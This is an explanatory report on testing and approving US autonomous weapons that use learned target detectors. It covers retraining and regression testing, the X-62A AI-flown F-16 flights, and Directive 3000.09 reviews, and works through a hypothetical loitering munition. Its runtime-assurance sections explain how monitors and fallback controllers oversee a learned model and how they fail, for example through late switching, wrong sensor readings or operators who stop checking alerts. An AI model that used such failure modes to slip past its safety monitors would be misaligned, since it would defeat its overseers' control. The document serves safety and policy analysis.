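Test results apply only to the version of the model that produced them. Each retraining changes the model's performance, and the Department of Defense notes that testers cannot generally predict by how much. Its operational testing manual warns that even a second training run on the same data can produce a different model. The second run may start from different random weights, present the examples in a different order or use another version of a software library. Three hundred flights without a failure on one version therefore do not strictly bound the failure rate of the next.

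Flying them all again after every update is rarely practical, but the team can run the new version on its recorded inputs in a few hours. Suppose the old version mislabelled 100 of 10,000 recorded pictures and the new one mislabels 85. Accuracy has risen from 99 to 99.15 per cent, but the new version may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 25 others. If the corrected errors were missed launchers and the new ones are trucks labelled as launchers, the update has made an unintended engagement more likely.

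Regression testing checks that an update has not damaged something that used to work. The department advises testing worst-case as well as average performance in a system that keeps learning. A retrained model raises the same concern, so testers should repeat the adversarial search and not just retest old failures, because retraining may have removed those failures and created others on similar inputs.

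A fixed library of recordings also becomes less useful as it is reused. Developers who see the results after every update will tend to fit the model to those recordings, so its score will rise faster than its performance elsewhere. The independent test set should therefore be kept from developers, and the manual also provides for adding to it over time. Under the manual, testers should also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for a different computer.

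### Whether narrow use makes testing adequate

One way to handle these limits is to restrict a weapon's use enough that ordinary testing can cover it. Sparrow and colleagues accept that ordinary methods work for autonomous functions with few inputs. Engineers can test anti-lock brakes thoroughly, for example, because the brakes act when a simple sensor reading passes a threshold. A ship's gun that fires only at very fast objects approaching from the open sea could be almost as easy to test, if speed and direction alone determine what it attacks.

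Narrow use also reduces opportunities for error, which were very numerous for Patriot in 2003. A weapon that attacks 1 per cent of the harmless objects it meets would make, on average, 0.2 wrong attacks among 20 such objects and 20,000 among two million. One per cent is the highest rate still plausible after 300 independent trials without a wrong attack.

Porter and colleagues suggest widening a system's use in stages, much as hospitals train medical residents. The military would first field the least risky capability under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with riskier ones. For example, a drone could search for launchers without permission to fire and log every truck it would have attacked. If 20 drones each met ten vehicles a day, they would collect 30,000 cases in 150 days. Someone would have to find out what each vehicle was. Many cases would also involve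 the same vehicles on the same roads, so the data would provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials.

Even repeated trials cannot practically rule out very rare failures. Sparrow and colleagues note that the Pentagon fields systems containing energetic materials, such as explosives, after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million. Testing alone could not establish this, since even the one-in-a-million bound would take about three million independent trials without a failure. Engineers can analyse explosives because they understand the chemistry and physics fairly well, but they have no comparable theory of learned detectors. The mathematical guarantees available for large networks cover only tiny changes to particular images.

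A narrow mission can still involve a wide range of inputs. A commander can confine a drone to one valley for one hour, but its camera may still deliver more than a million numbers in every frame. Anti-lock brakes, by contrast, are easy to test even though cars drive almost everywhere, because few numbers enter the decision. Confining the drone to the valley excludes snow and city streets, but the detector could still mistake a timber truck for a launcher after the truck moves half a metre.

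The case for narrow use is therefore strongest when the limits do not depend on the detector. Testers can use ordinary methods to check a rule that forbids firing at slow objects or outside a marked area, and the rule still protects people when the detector is wrong. If civilian trucks use the road and only the detector can tell them from launchers, 300 flights without a wrong attack are still consistent with a system that wrongly attacks one in every hundred trucks.

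## The X-62A test aircraft and runtime assurance

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force and DARPA used to let machine-learning agents control the flight path while a pilot on board stood ready to take over. An agent is a program that repeatedly reads the aircraft's situation and chooses the next command. The flights are a simple case of runtime assurance, a design in which a dependable backup replaces a learned model when the model appears untrustworthy. This protection does not depend on the learned model being right, but it works much better for flying than for choosing targets.

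### The flights of 2022 and 2023

The X-62A, also called VISTA, has two seats, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, three companies and a university laboratory flew their AI agents in it at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program used dogfighting (combat within visual range) as its test problem. These first flights used simulated opponents and weapons.

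The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, so the flights tested a succession of software versions.

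In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won, and that an agent which had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in an earlier simulator contest had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

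The safety pilots could disengage the agent through an independent control, and Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in this role because the risk was high and there was no such control. By the method used for repeated trials, even 21 uneventful flights with unchanged software would put the upper bound on the proportion of flights needing intervention at about 13 per cent. Kohler describes the pilots as the safeguard and mentions no automatic monitor.

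Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that about two dozen similar flights had followed by May 2024. On one of them, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat as the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Copp also reports that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

### Differences between simulation and flight

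Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said that the first flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's statement does not describe the differences. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Copp that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork". The agents learned mostly in a simulator, and engineers fed data from each flight back into it.

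The differences could have been larger if the agents had needed to find their opponents. Brigadier General James Valpiani, a later DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that agents on the X-62A had received "perfect" information and had worked with simulations instead of live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the aircraft's tests had not included contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The early flights are therefore good evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter, but they provide very little evidence of how it would cope with haze, decoys or a wrong label.

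### How runtime assurance works

The Department of Defense's Guidebook describes a learned model that performs well on average and runs in parallel with a less capable but more dependable one. For example, an agent might be flying a jet that must stay above 1,500 metres.

Many times a second, the agent (the learned controller) proposes a command, such as lowering the nose. Before the command takes effect, a monitor uses the jet's height and rate of descent to calculate how low the jet would go if the fallback controller took over now. If that lowest height is above the limit, the decision module passes on the agent's command. Otherwise it discards the command and connects the fallback controller, which levels the wings and pulls up.

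If the jet is descending at *v* metres per second, the switch takes *t* seconds, and the fallback produces a steady upward acceleration *a*, the lowest safe height for switching is

floor + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a descent of 200 metres per second, a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, that is

1,500 + 100 + 500 = 2,100 metres

The calculation does not depend on why the agent dives. A tiny change in the agent's input might turn a climb into a dive, but the jet would still stay above 1,500 metres as long as the measurements are correct and the pull-up works.

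The decision module must also return control to the agent eventually. If it did this as soon as the jet was back above 2,100 metres, the agent might immediately dive again, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, for example by requiring a steady climb through 2,500 metres.

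### Checking the learned model itself

A decision module can also look for signs that the learned model is unreliable. The Department of Defense suggests checking whether the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during learning, whether the input lies outside the model's training and test data, whether the output lies outside the range seen during learning, and whether the output is currently sensitive to very small input changes.

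The last of these is a direct test for brittleness. In an armed drone, the monitor could make 100 slightly altered copies of a camera frame, run them through the detector, and reject the original label if any copy received a different one. At 0.44 milliseconds per image, the speed of the compact radar classifier in *ARMOR*, this would take 44 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so the monitor would fall behind. A full detector would probably be slower still. The check can also miss a sensitive frame. If 1 per cent of possible copies would change the label, all 100 would still keep the original label about 37 per cent of the time.

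The department notes that building a module to answer such questions accurately may require developmental test results, such as a map of the conditions in which the detector fails. Any gaps in the map would then carry over to the module.

### Why flight limits are easier than target labels

Engineers can specify a minimum height, a maximum speed or a maximum wing load, and a monitor can check each limit from a few measurements. To check a target label, the monitor would have to establish whether an object labelled "launcher" is a launcher. A monitor that could do this reliably could serve as the detector itself.

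The four questions do not get around this, because a wrong label on a familiar-looking truck can be as stable as a correct one.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful for targeting, because it only has to catch some of the errors and can be biased towards refusing. Suppose a drone's detector accepts 90 real launchers and 10 trucks as targets. A radar check that rejects 80 per cent of those trucks and 20 per cent of the launchers would leave 72 launchers and 2 trucks. The drone would attack 8 fewer trucks but also 18 fewer launchers. However, the 80 per cent is a test result and may not hold for other trucks or in other weather. The height calculation has a firmer basis, since engineers understand how a jet pulls out of a dive.

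Runtime assurance is better suited to enforcing limits that do not depend on the detector, such as a marked area or a minimum target speed.

### What a weapon can fall back on

A jet's fallback controller has to keep the aircraft flying, whereas a weapon can often hold fire. Holding fire is the safest choice for a drone whose apparent target may be a timber truck, but a poor one for an air-defence battery facing a real missile. A defensive weapon may therefore have no fallback that is safe both when the threat is real and when it is a false alarm.

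Using the operator as a fallback requires a working radio link and enough time. If a drone approaching at 60 metres per second flags uncertainty 600 metres from the target, the operator has ten seconds to respond, including any delay in the link. When the fallback is a person, the Department of Defense wants testers to look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. The weapon also needs another fallback in case jamming cuts the link.

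Aborting means breaking off the attack, which Directive 3000.09 can also require. Before releasing the missile, the drone can fly to a waiting area. After release, the missile has to steer away or destroy itself before it gets too close to the target for this to help. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that needs two seconds to turn clear must begin turning at least 600 metres from the target.

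### The failures that the design adds

The switch to the fallback controller can happen too late even when the monitor and the fallback both work correctly. If switching controllers in the jet example takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, a jet that starts switching at 2,100 metres loses 300 metres before the pull-up begins and another 500 during it. It bottoms out at 1,300 metres, 200 below the limit. A human pilot may need even longer to take over, and in a pass like those of September 2023 would have hardly any time to react after the agent made a mistake.

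The monitor can also be wrong. If the altimeter reads 300 metres too high, the switch begins at a true height of 1,800 metres and the jet goes 300 metres below its floor. A monitor that checks a detector ten times a second and wrongly rejects one result in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. If an operator has to review each one, they may start approving the rejected results without looking, including those the monitor was right to reject.

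The fallback may create a danger, for example by pulling a jet up into the path of another aircraft. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers to verify the monitor, the fallback, the switch to the fallback and back, and the interactions among them, and to check that the whole arrangement works within the available power and cooling. The fallback also makes test results harder to interpret, because twenty successful flights may mean that the learned model is good or that the fallback repeatedly prevented it from failing. Testers therefore need a record of every switch.

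Runtime assurance may make a learned controller easier to certify as airworthy, because engineers can analyse a simple monitor and fallback with familiar methods even if they cannot predict everything the agent will do. The department warns that the design affects the testing behind airworthiness, safety and cyber certifications, and wants testers to tell developers early about the likely cost and delay. The X-62A flights are a weak precedent for certifying an agent to fly without a pilot on board, since the pilot was the independent control. An airworthiness finding would show that the aircraft can fly safely, but not that it will attack only the right targets.

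### The X-62A and its successors since 2025

The Air Force has begun to give the X-62A's agents real sensor data. *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* (Kohler) describes an upgrade of the aircraft's mission systems that was under way in December 2025. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared pod to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. The success rate is unknown without the number of attempts. The intercepts are evidence that an agent can steer towards a target using a real sensor, but not that it can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

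*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, by Kohler, reports that a parallel programme that month tested safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Using such rules is closer to automatic runtime assurance than relying on a safety pilot alone, but Kohler does not say how often they intervened. Army Recognition describes separate missile-evasion tests in which a Lockheed Martin agent manoeuvred within the aircraft's structural and handling limits, and engineers replayed the flight data in simulation.

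In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 from the standard fleet for the first time under DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme. DARPA (2026) says a conversion kit lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents will have the same sensors as other F-16s and the same limits on their knowledge as human pilots. They will start with dogfights and progress to four-against-four combat beyond visual range. DARPA plans to transfer the resulting agents to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters.

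The Air Force is already buying these jets. In June 2026 it cleared two types for production, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and it wants at least 500 jets by 2032. A YFQ-42A had crashed in April because of a glitch in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Tests resumed in May. The YFQ-42A was cleared five months before it first fired a missile. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported the firing on 30 November.

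The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserves every release decision for a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator decides on each shot and the software performs the steps that follow. On its own, White's wording would also fit an aircraft that picks its own targets inside an area the pilot has marked, which the first statement forbids.

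In Anduril's account of the YFQ-44A's first shot, reported in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. This sequence follows the stricter reading. Software can verify that such an order exists about as easily as it can verify a height, but it cannot verify that the operator was right about the target. If a learned model identified the track, the operator may be relying on that model's label. Neither American shot tested this, because both aircraft types fired at digital targets. An Australian MQ-28 hit a real target drone in December 2025, but its crew knew in advance what the target was.

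## How a US autonomous weapon is approved under Directive 3000.09

Three senior officials normally have to approve a US autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. This review is in addition to the ordinary rules for buying, testing and certifying weapons. Some weapons are exempt, mainly defensive ones that an operator supervises, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

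Officials reviewing a weapon under Directive 3000.09 have to judge the risk that it will attack the wrong target. A brittle target detector can add to that risk, so they have to consider brittleness even though the directive does not use the word.

### Who decides and what they check

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the development review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the fielding review. Each review requires approval from all three officials, so any one of them can block a weapon.

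A working group supports the senior reviewers. Its members come from the policy, legal, testing, AI and acquisition offices and the Joint Staff. The armed services can also ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite of the Directive added this group and a flowchart but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a weapon for production. For others, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, but tests, exercises and experiments do not count. A company can therefore train a detector, and the Army can fly it on a test range, before any senior official has reviewed the weapon.

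| Subject | Development review | Fielding review |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that they can, with the real interfaces, doctrine and training |
| Limits of an attack | The weapon will finish within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
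| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | The test plans suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
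| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the weapon |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Officials explicitly check the risks to non-targets only in the development review, when most of the evidence comes from prototypes. In the fielding review, they consider those risks less directly, through the test results and the law of war.

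The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the under secretary's staff published the Guidebook. But the under secretary approves or rejects a weapon only in the development review, before much of the testing has taken place. In the fielding review, the office can give its views only through the working group.

### Where a brittle detector matters in the review

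The officials consider the weapon's design and planned use together when they judge the risk to non-targets. A detector that labels one timber truck in 50 as a missile launcher could pass if the weapon checks every detection with radar, or if commanders will use the weapon only where there are no such trucks. Without safeguards like these, even a detector with a much lower error rate might be too dangerous.

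The Department of Defense also wants tests to give enough confidence that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but it does not say how robust is sufficient. For AI, testers have to show that the model is robust "according to design requirements", so what they test depends largely on the requirements the programme office wrote. If these specify only 95 per cent accuracy on an agreed set of photographs, a detector can meet them and still be very sensitive to small changes. If they also limit how many trucks the detector may relabel as launchers after a slight change to the picture, testers have to measure that sensitivity.

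Test plans must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Consequences are a sensible basis for the standard because nobody knows the probability of a wrong attack before the tests. A munition that attacks vehicles on a road used by civilians needs more thorough testing than one that attacks uncrewed boats far out at sea. With a learned model, the difference in cost can be large because, as the Department of Defense notes in the Guidebook, sensitivity to small changes generally requires testers to sample the inputs more densely.

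Before it is fielded, the weapon also needs a monitoring regime that can identify changes in its data inputs, which should help detect distribution shift. If a new camera produces darker pictures, or the weapon moves from desert to snow, simple statistics such as average brightness will show the change. Brittleness is harder to monitor this way, because a detector can mislabel a truck that has moved half a metre while all such statistics stay the same. Catching such errors requires a record of what the weapon attacked and what its detector received. A munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys this record unless it transmits the pictures first.

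The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Correcting a learned detector usually means retraining it, and a team can demonstrate that it can do this overnight without showing that the new version is safer.

### What the Guidebook adds

The Department of Defense makes the link to brittleness explicit in the Guidebook's section on certification. It describes brittleness in autonomous weapons as "a potential source of unintended engagements to be accounted for in the approval process". A table in the same section lists the concern that brittleness raises for each kind of certification:

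| Certification or review | Concern raised by brittleness |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 approval | Unintended engagements |
| Safety | Predictability |
| Airworthiness | Predictability |
| Accreditation of the model | Reproducibility |
| Responsible AI | Reliability |
| Cybersecurity, interoperability, training data | None listed |

Accreditation is an official finding that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Reproducibility matters because the people who accredit a detector rely on test results, and a second team may get different results from nearly identical pictures. Safety engineers need to predict what the equipment will do so they can guard against the dangerous cases. For airworthiness, brittleness matters most in a model that helps fly the aircraft, since a small change in its input could cause a sudden dive.

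A detector can do badly on one of these concerns and well on another. For example, it might label a timber truck "lorry" in one frame and "bus" in the next, when the weapon is not permitted to attack either. The detector is unpredictable and its results are hard to reproduce, but this fault will not cause an unintended engagement. Another detector might label every picture of a certain crane as a launcher. Any team could reproduce that result, and the weapon would attack the crane. An accreditation or an airworthiness certificate therefore cannot replace evidence about unintended engagements.

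The department calls for programmes to identify and mitigate brittleness for safety, airworthiness and responsible AI, but reviewers deciding whether to approve an autonomous weapon need only account for it. They could do so by deciding that the radar, the engagement logic or the limits on use make the brittleness tolerable.

The table lists robustness, meaning worst-case performance, separately and links it to unintended engagements and loss of control. The department also wants reviewers to establish that gaps or imbalances in the training data create no unacceptable risk of unintended engagements. A team that reports only sensitivity to small changes would therefore leave out part of the evidence the Guidebook calls for.

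The Guidebook does not bind the three officials. It is guidance for government test teams, whereas the Directive is policy and assigns the officials duties. A programme that submits no measurements of its detector's sensitivity has ignored good advice but has not necessarily broken the Directive. In practice, the Guidebook takes effect through test teams, who can insist on such measurements when planning tests, and through officials who know enough to ask for them.

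### Failure and acceptable risk

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of a weapon's intended function, or its inability to perform "as intended or designed". Suppose a detector's specification allows it to mislabel one truck in 500. A detector that makes this error is arguably performing as designed, but no commander intended to attack the truck. The definition applies when performance does not match either the intent or the design, so the error counts as a failure even though the detector meets its specification.

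The department asks programmes only to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and it leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable. Collateral damage counts as an unintended engagement only when it reaches "unacceptable levels". The reviewers therefore disregard collateral damage below that threshold and accept some risk of unintended engagements.

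These words have no numerical threshold attached. The department has assigned the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but neither the Directive nor the Guidebook's discussion of certification sets such a threshold, and none appears to be public. The Directive also applies Military Standard 882E, the department's general standard for system safety, which ranks accidents by severity and probability for all kinds of equipment and sets no limit specific to autonomous targeting.

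There are good reasons not to set one maximum error rate for every weapon. A ship's crew might accept many false alarms from a gun that defends the ship against missiles, but the same rate could be intolerable in a munition that searches a road. It is also difficult to agree on what to count. In 2003, Patriot's error rate was tiny per coalition flight but 18 per cent per engagement.

The Department of Defense warns in the Guidebook that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the best person or the average one, and to peak or average performance.

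Each weapon could still have its own numerical standard. Test teams need one to work out how many trials to run. It would also help officials resist pressure to approve a weapon when the programme is late and a commander wants it. Without a standard, two weapons with the same test record could get opposite decisions, and it would be hard to argue that either decision was wrong.

The public record contains almost nothing about past decisions, which might show what the officials accept. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, that no weapon had yet had to undergo senior review. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the process had started under the new version, but the department refused to comment on any particular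 weapon. Congress may learn more than the public does. No published review shows how officials weighed a brittle detector, so the example has to be an invented weapon.

### An invented munition before formal development

The Army wants a small munition that circles over an area, looks for mobile missile launchers and dives on the first one it finds. A learned detector finds the launchers in images from the munition's camera. Jamming will probably cut the radio link, so no operator will confirm the target. The munition is therefore autonomous, and it needs both reviews because it is an offensive weapon that nobody supervises.

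For the development review, the Army has results from a prototype detector, which labelled 200 of 10,000 pictures of civilian trucks (2 per cent) as launchers. The developers then made 100 copies of each picture, each a little brighter or darker or shifted by a few pixels. For 900 of the 10,000 pictures, the detector labelled the original or at least one copy as a launcher. The detector might therefore mislabel another 700 trucks under slightly different conditions, or 3.5 for every truck it mislabelled in the original pictures.

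These results are for single pictures. The munition will see each truck many times as it circles, and the Army doesn't yet know whether the wrong labels will persist. None of the pictures comes from the country where the Army expects to use the weapon, and the Army's data includes no launchers under camouflage nets.

At this stage, the officials have to verify the design and the plans. They could refuse approval, but the prototype's error rate alone may not be reason enough, because development exists partly to solve such problems. They would have good reason to ask for a design that accepts a target only after the detector has labelled it a launcher from three widely separated directions. A log that looks like a launch rail from one side often won't from another, so this requirement would stop many errors that a rule about successive frames would miss.

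The officials could also ask for test plans that use pictures of trucks from the intended region and keep those pictures from the developers, and for a way to transmit the munition's sensor data from before it dived. The Directive's flowchart has only two outcomes, proceed or stop, and does not mention conditional approval. But the text refers to the "scope" of an earlier approval, so the officials can presumably approve one version of a weapon for one kind of use.

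### The same munition before fielding

Three years later, the Army returns with tests of the whole munition. In live flights and simulations, it encountered 1,000 different trucks and would have attacked two of them. The sun was less than 15 degrees above the horizon in 100 of the encounters, including both of those errors. The Army could forbid attacks when the sun is that low. The munition made no errors in the other 900 encounters, but the remaining risk may not be close to zero.

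The evidence on sensitivity supports a different conclusion. The test team made 100 versions of each recording, with slight alterations similar to the differences between real flights, and ran them through the munition's software. The munition attacked the two trucks it had attacked in the original tests in 40 per cent of their altered versions. It also attacked another 30 trucks, which it had originally left alone, in an average of 5 per cent of theirs. Nine of these 30 were low-sun cases.

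If the munition flew past the same 1,000 trucks again, the expected number of wrong attacks would be

2 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.05 = 2.3

Outside the low-sun cases, it would be

21 × 0.05 = 1.05

A ban on attacks in low sun would therefore remove just over half of the expected errors, and the munition would still attack about 0.12 per cent of the trucks it met. The tests recorded no such attack, but with 1.05 errors expected, that would happen by chance about a third of the time. The 21 trucks have nothing obvious in common, so the Army can't write another rule to exclude them.

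The danger depends on the number of trucks in the search area. The table gives the chance that the munition attacks a truck on a mission where it encounters all of them and no launcher, assuming the errors are independent.

| Trucks met on the mission | Attacks allowed at any hour | No attacks in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Keeping the munition away from busy roads lowers the risk far more than restricting the hours. The officials might limit each search to 25 square kilometres and 30 minutes, in places where recent surveillance has shown almost no civilian traffic. These limits reduce the risk even when the detector is wrong. A limit on target type is weaker because it depends on the detector. If the Army restricts the munition to two models of launcher, the munition won't attack tanks or radars that it labels correctly, but it could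 still attack a truck that it mislabels as a permitted launcher.

Since nobody supervises the munition after launch, the commander has to exercise judgement when choosing the area and the time. The Department of Defense expects the requirement for human judgement to be stated as a testable hypothesis. Testers might show commanders hour-old surveillance pictures and measure how often they correctly predict that the munition will meet no more than two trucks. If the commanders are often wrong, the Army cannot reliably arrange the missions in the last row of the table.

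Much would remain unknown after this work. The altered recordings may not vary as real flights do. With only two wrong attacks in 1,000 trials, the standard 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.63 per cent, almost three times the estimate of 0.23 per cent. The enemy may use decoys that the Army has never seen, or park launchers among civilian trucks, forcing commanders to hold back or accept a higher risk.

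The three officials could approve the munition within these limits, approve it only with an operator who selects each target, send it back for more tests or refuse it. An official who thinks mainly of the troops a launcher could kill might accept a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting a truck on a mission. Another might not, especially if the Army plans hundreds of missions, since 200 missions at that rate would lead to about one wrong attack. The Directive doesn't favour either view. If the officials approve the munition, commanders have to use it in a way consistent with its testing and approval.

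### When the Army retrains the detector

After a few months, the enemy starts hiding launchers under nets, and the munition misses most of them. The developers add 3,000 pictures of netted launchers to the training data and retrain the detector. The camera, the engagement logic and the list of permitted targets stay the same. The Army then has to decide whether the retrained munition needs a new senior review.

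Under the Department of Defense policy, a variant of an approved system needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The policy contains no test for "substantially" and does not mention retraining.

The detector's weights should probably count as part of the "system algorithms", because they determine which objects get the label "launcher". The nets are also an enemy countermeasure that the earlier approval may not have covered. The Army could still argue that very little has changed, since the munition has the same job in the same places and only the values of the weights in the detector's code are different.

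Counting how many weights changed would not settle the argument. Retraining from a new random start can alter nearly all of them and leave the detector's behaviour much the same, while a small adjustment can change the labels of one kind of object completely. It is more useful to compare what the two versions do. On the 1,000 recordings and their altered copies, suppose the results are:

| Expected wrong attacks | Approved version | Retrained version |
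|---|---|---|
| Low sun (100 trucks) | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| Other conditions (900 trucks) | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The retrained version makes fewer errors overall and finds launchers under nets. But the munition is not allowed to attack in low sun, so only the middle row applies in use. In that row, the expected number of wrong attacks has risen by more than 40 per cent. The officials set the limits to suit the old detector's weaknesses, and the new detector has different ones. The best argument for another review is that the evidence behind the limits no longer applies, even though the target list and the mission are the same.

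It is not clear who would make that argument. The armed services have to submit weapons that need approval, and the working group advises on whether a weapon needs it "when requested". The service that wants the update therefore decides first whether anyone else should review it. When a service relies on one of the exemptions, the department wants that decision documented. The Directive has no similar instruction for when a service decides that a retrained weapon is still within its old approval.

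Requiring a senior review after every retraining would delay corrections. Each retraining would need two rounds of approval, and the enemy might have switched from nets to something else by the time they ended. A detector with a known fault would stay in service while officials considered its replacement, which would defeat much of the purpose of the rule that engineers must be able to correct a weapon quickly.

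Even without a new review, the Army would have to test the change. After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes must undergo suitable testing, as directed by DOT&E, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Part of this policy suits hand-written software better than learned models. It provides for extra tests when a change creates a new "operating state" or alters how the weapon passes from one state to another. The retrained munition still searches, tracks and dives in the same order, but the retraining has changed how often a truck sets off the dive. An engineer who checked only the list of states could easily miss this change.

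DOT&E may also have fewer people to direct such work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

The officials could avoid much of the difficulty by defining the scope of their approval more precisely. They might allow retraining without another review as long as the camera, targets and engagement logic stay the same, and the rate of wrong attacks in permitted conditions stays below 0.2 per cent on recordings that the developers have never seen. The retrained version in the example has a rate of 0.17 per cent, so it would qualify if the independent recordings gave a similar result. The Directive gives no such number, but the approval would set one for this weapon. The Department of Defense similarly expects the people who accredit models to decide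 which revised versions need revalidation.

The wording of the Directive implies that each new version would have to be compared with the one the officials approved, not with the one before it. Ten successive updates that each raised the error rate by 5 per cent would together raise it by 63 per cent, though none would look substantial on its own.

### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the Directive, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. An update may have been issued without attracting publicity, so a programme office would need to check with the working group before relying on the old criteria.

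In the memorandum, the White House says it wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean a lighter review. But it also wants AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon adopted that definition in the Directive, the officials might have to ask how the munition behaves in snow even if the Army had designed it only for deserts. That would be a stricter test than robustness "according to design requirements".

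The same memorandum ordered standardised methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by 3 October). These could include thresholds, but the White House called for publication only "where appropriate".

The Directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before, CSIS notes. With annual reviews, a weapon that takes three years to develop could pass its development review under one set of criteria and face another before fielding. Congress may write some of the criteria into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would codify the existing review and set testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a requirement to report incidents and share details of safety testing with Congress.

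## When a US weapon can be fielded without the full review

The US military can field a weapon without approval from three senior officials if the weapon belongs to one of four exempt categories, or if the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review because of urgent military need. Neither the exemptions nor the waiver depends on how sensitive the weapon's target detector is to small changes, so an exempt weapon can use the same brittle model as one that requires review.

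### The four exemptions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts these weapons:

| Exempt weapon | What selects the target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | It has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon |
| Defence of bases with people in them, or of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board | Software, under an operator who can stop it | Materiel targets only, in time-critical or saturation attacks |
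| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Software, under an operator who can stop it | Materiel targets only |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon, such as a jammer | Software | Materiel targets only |

Materiel means equipment and supplies as opposed to people, but people may be inside the equipment, as they were in the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003.

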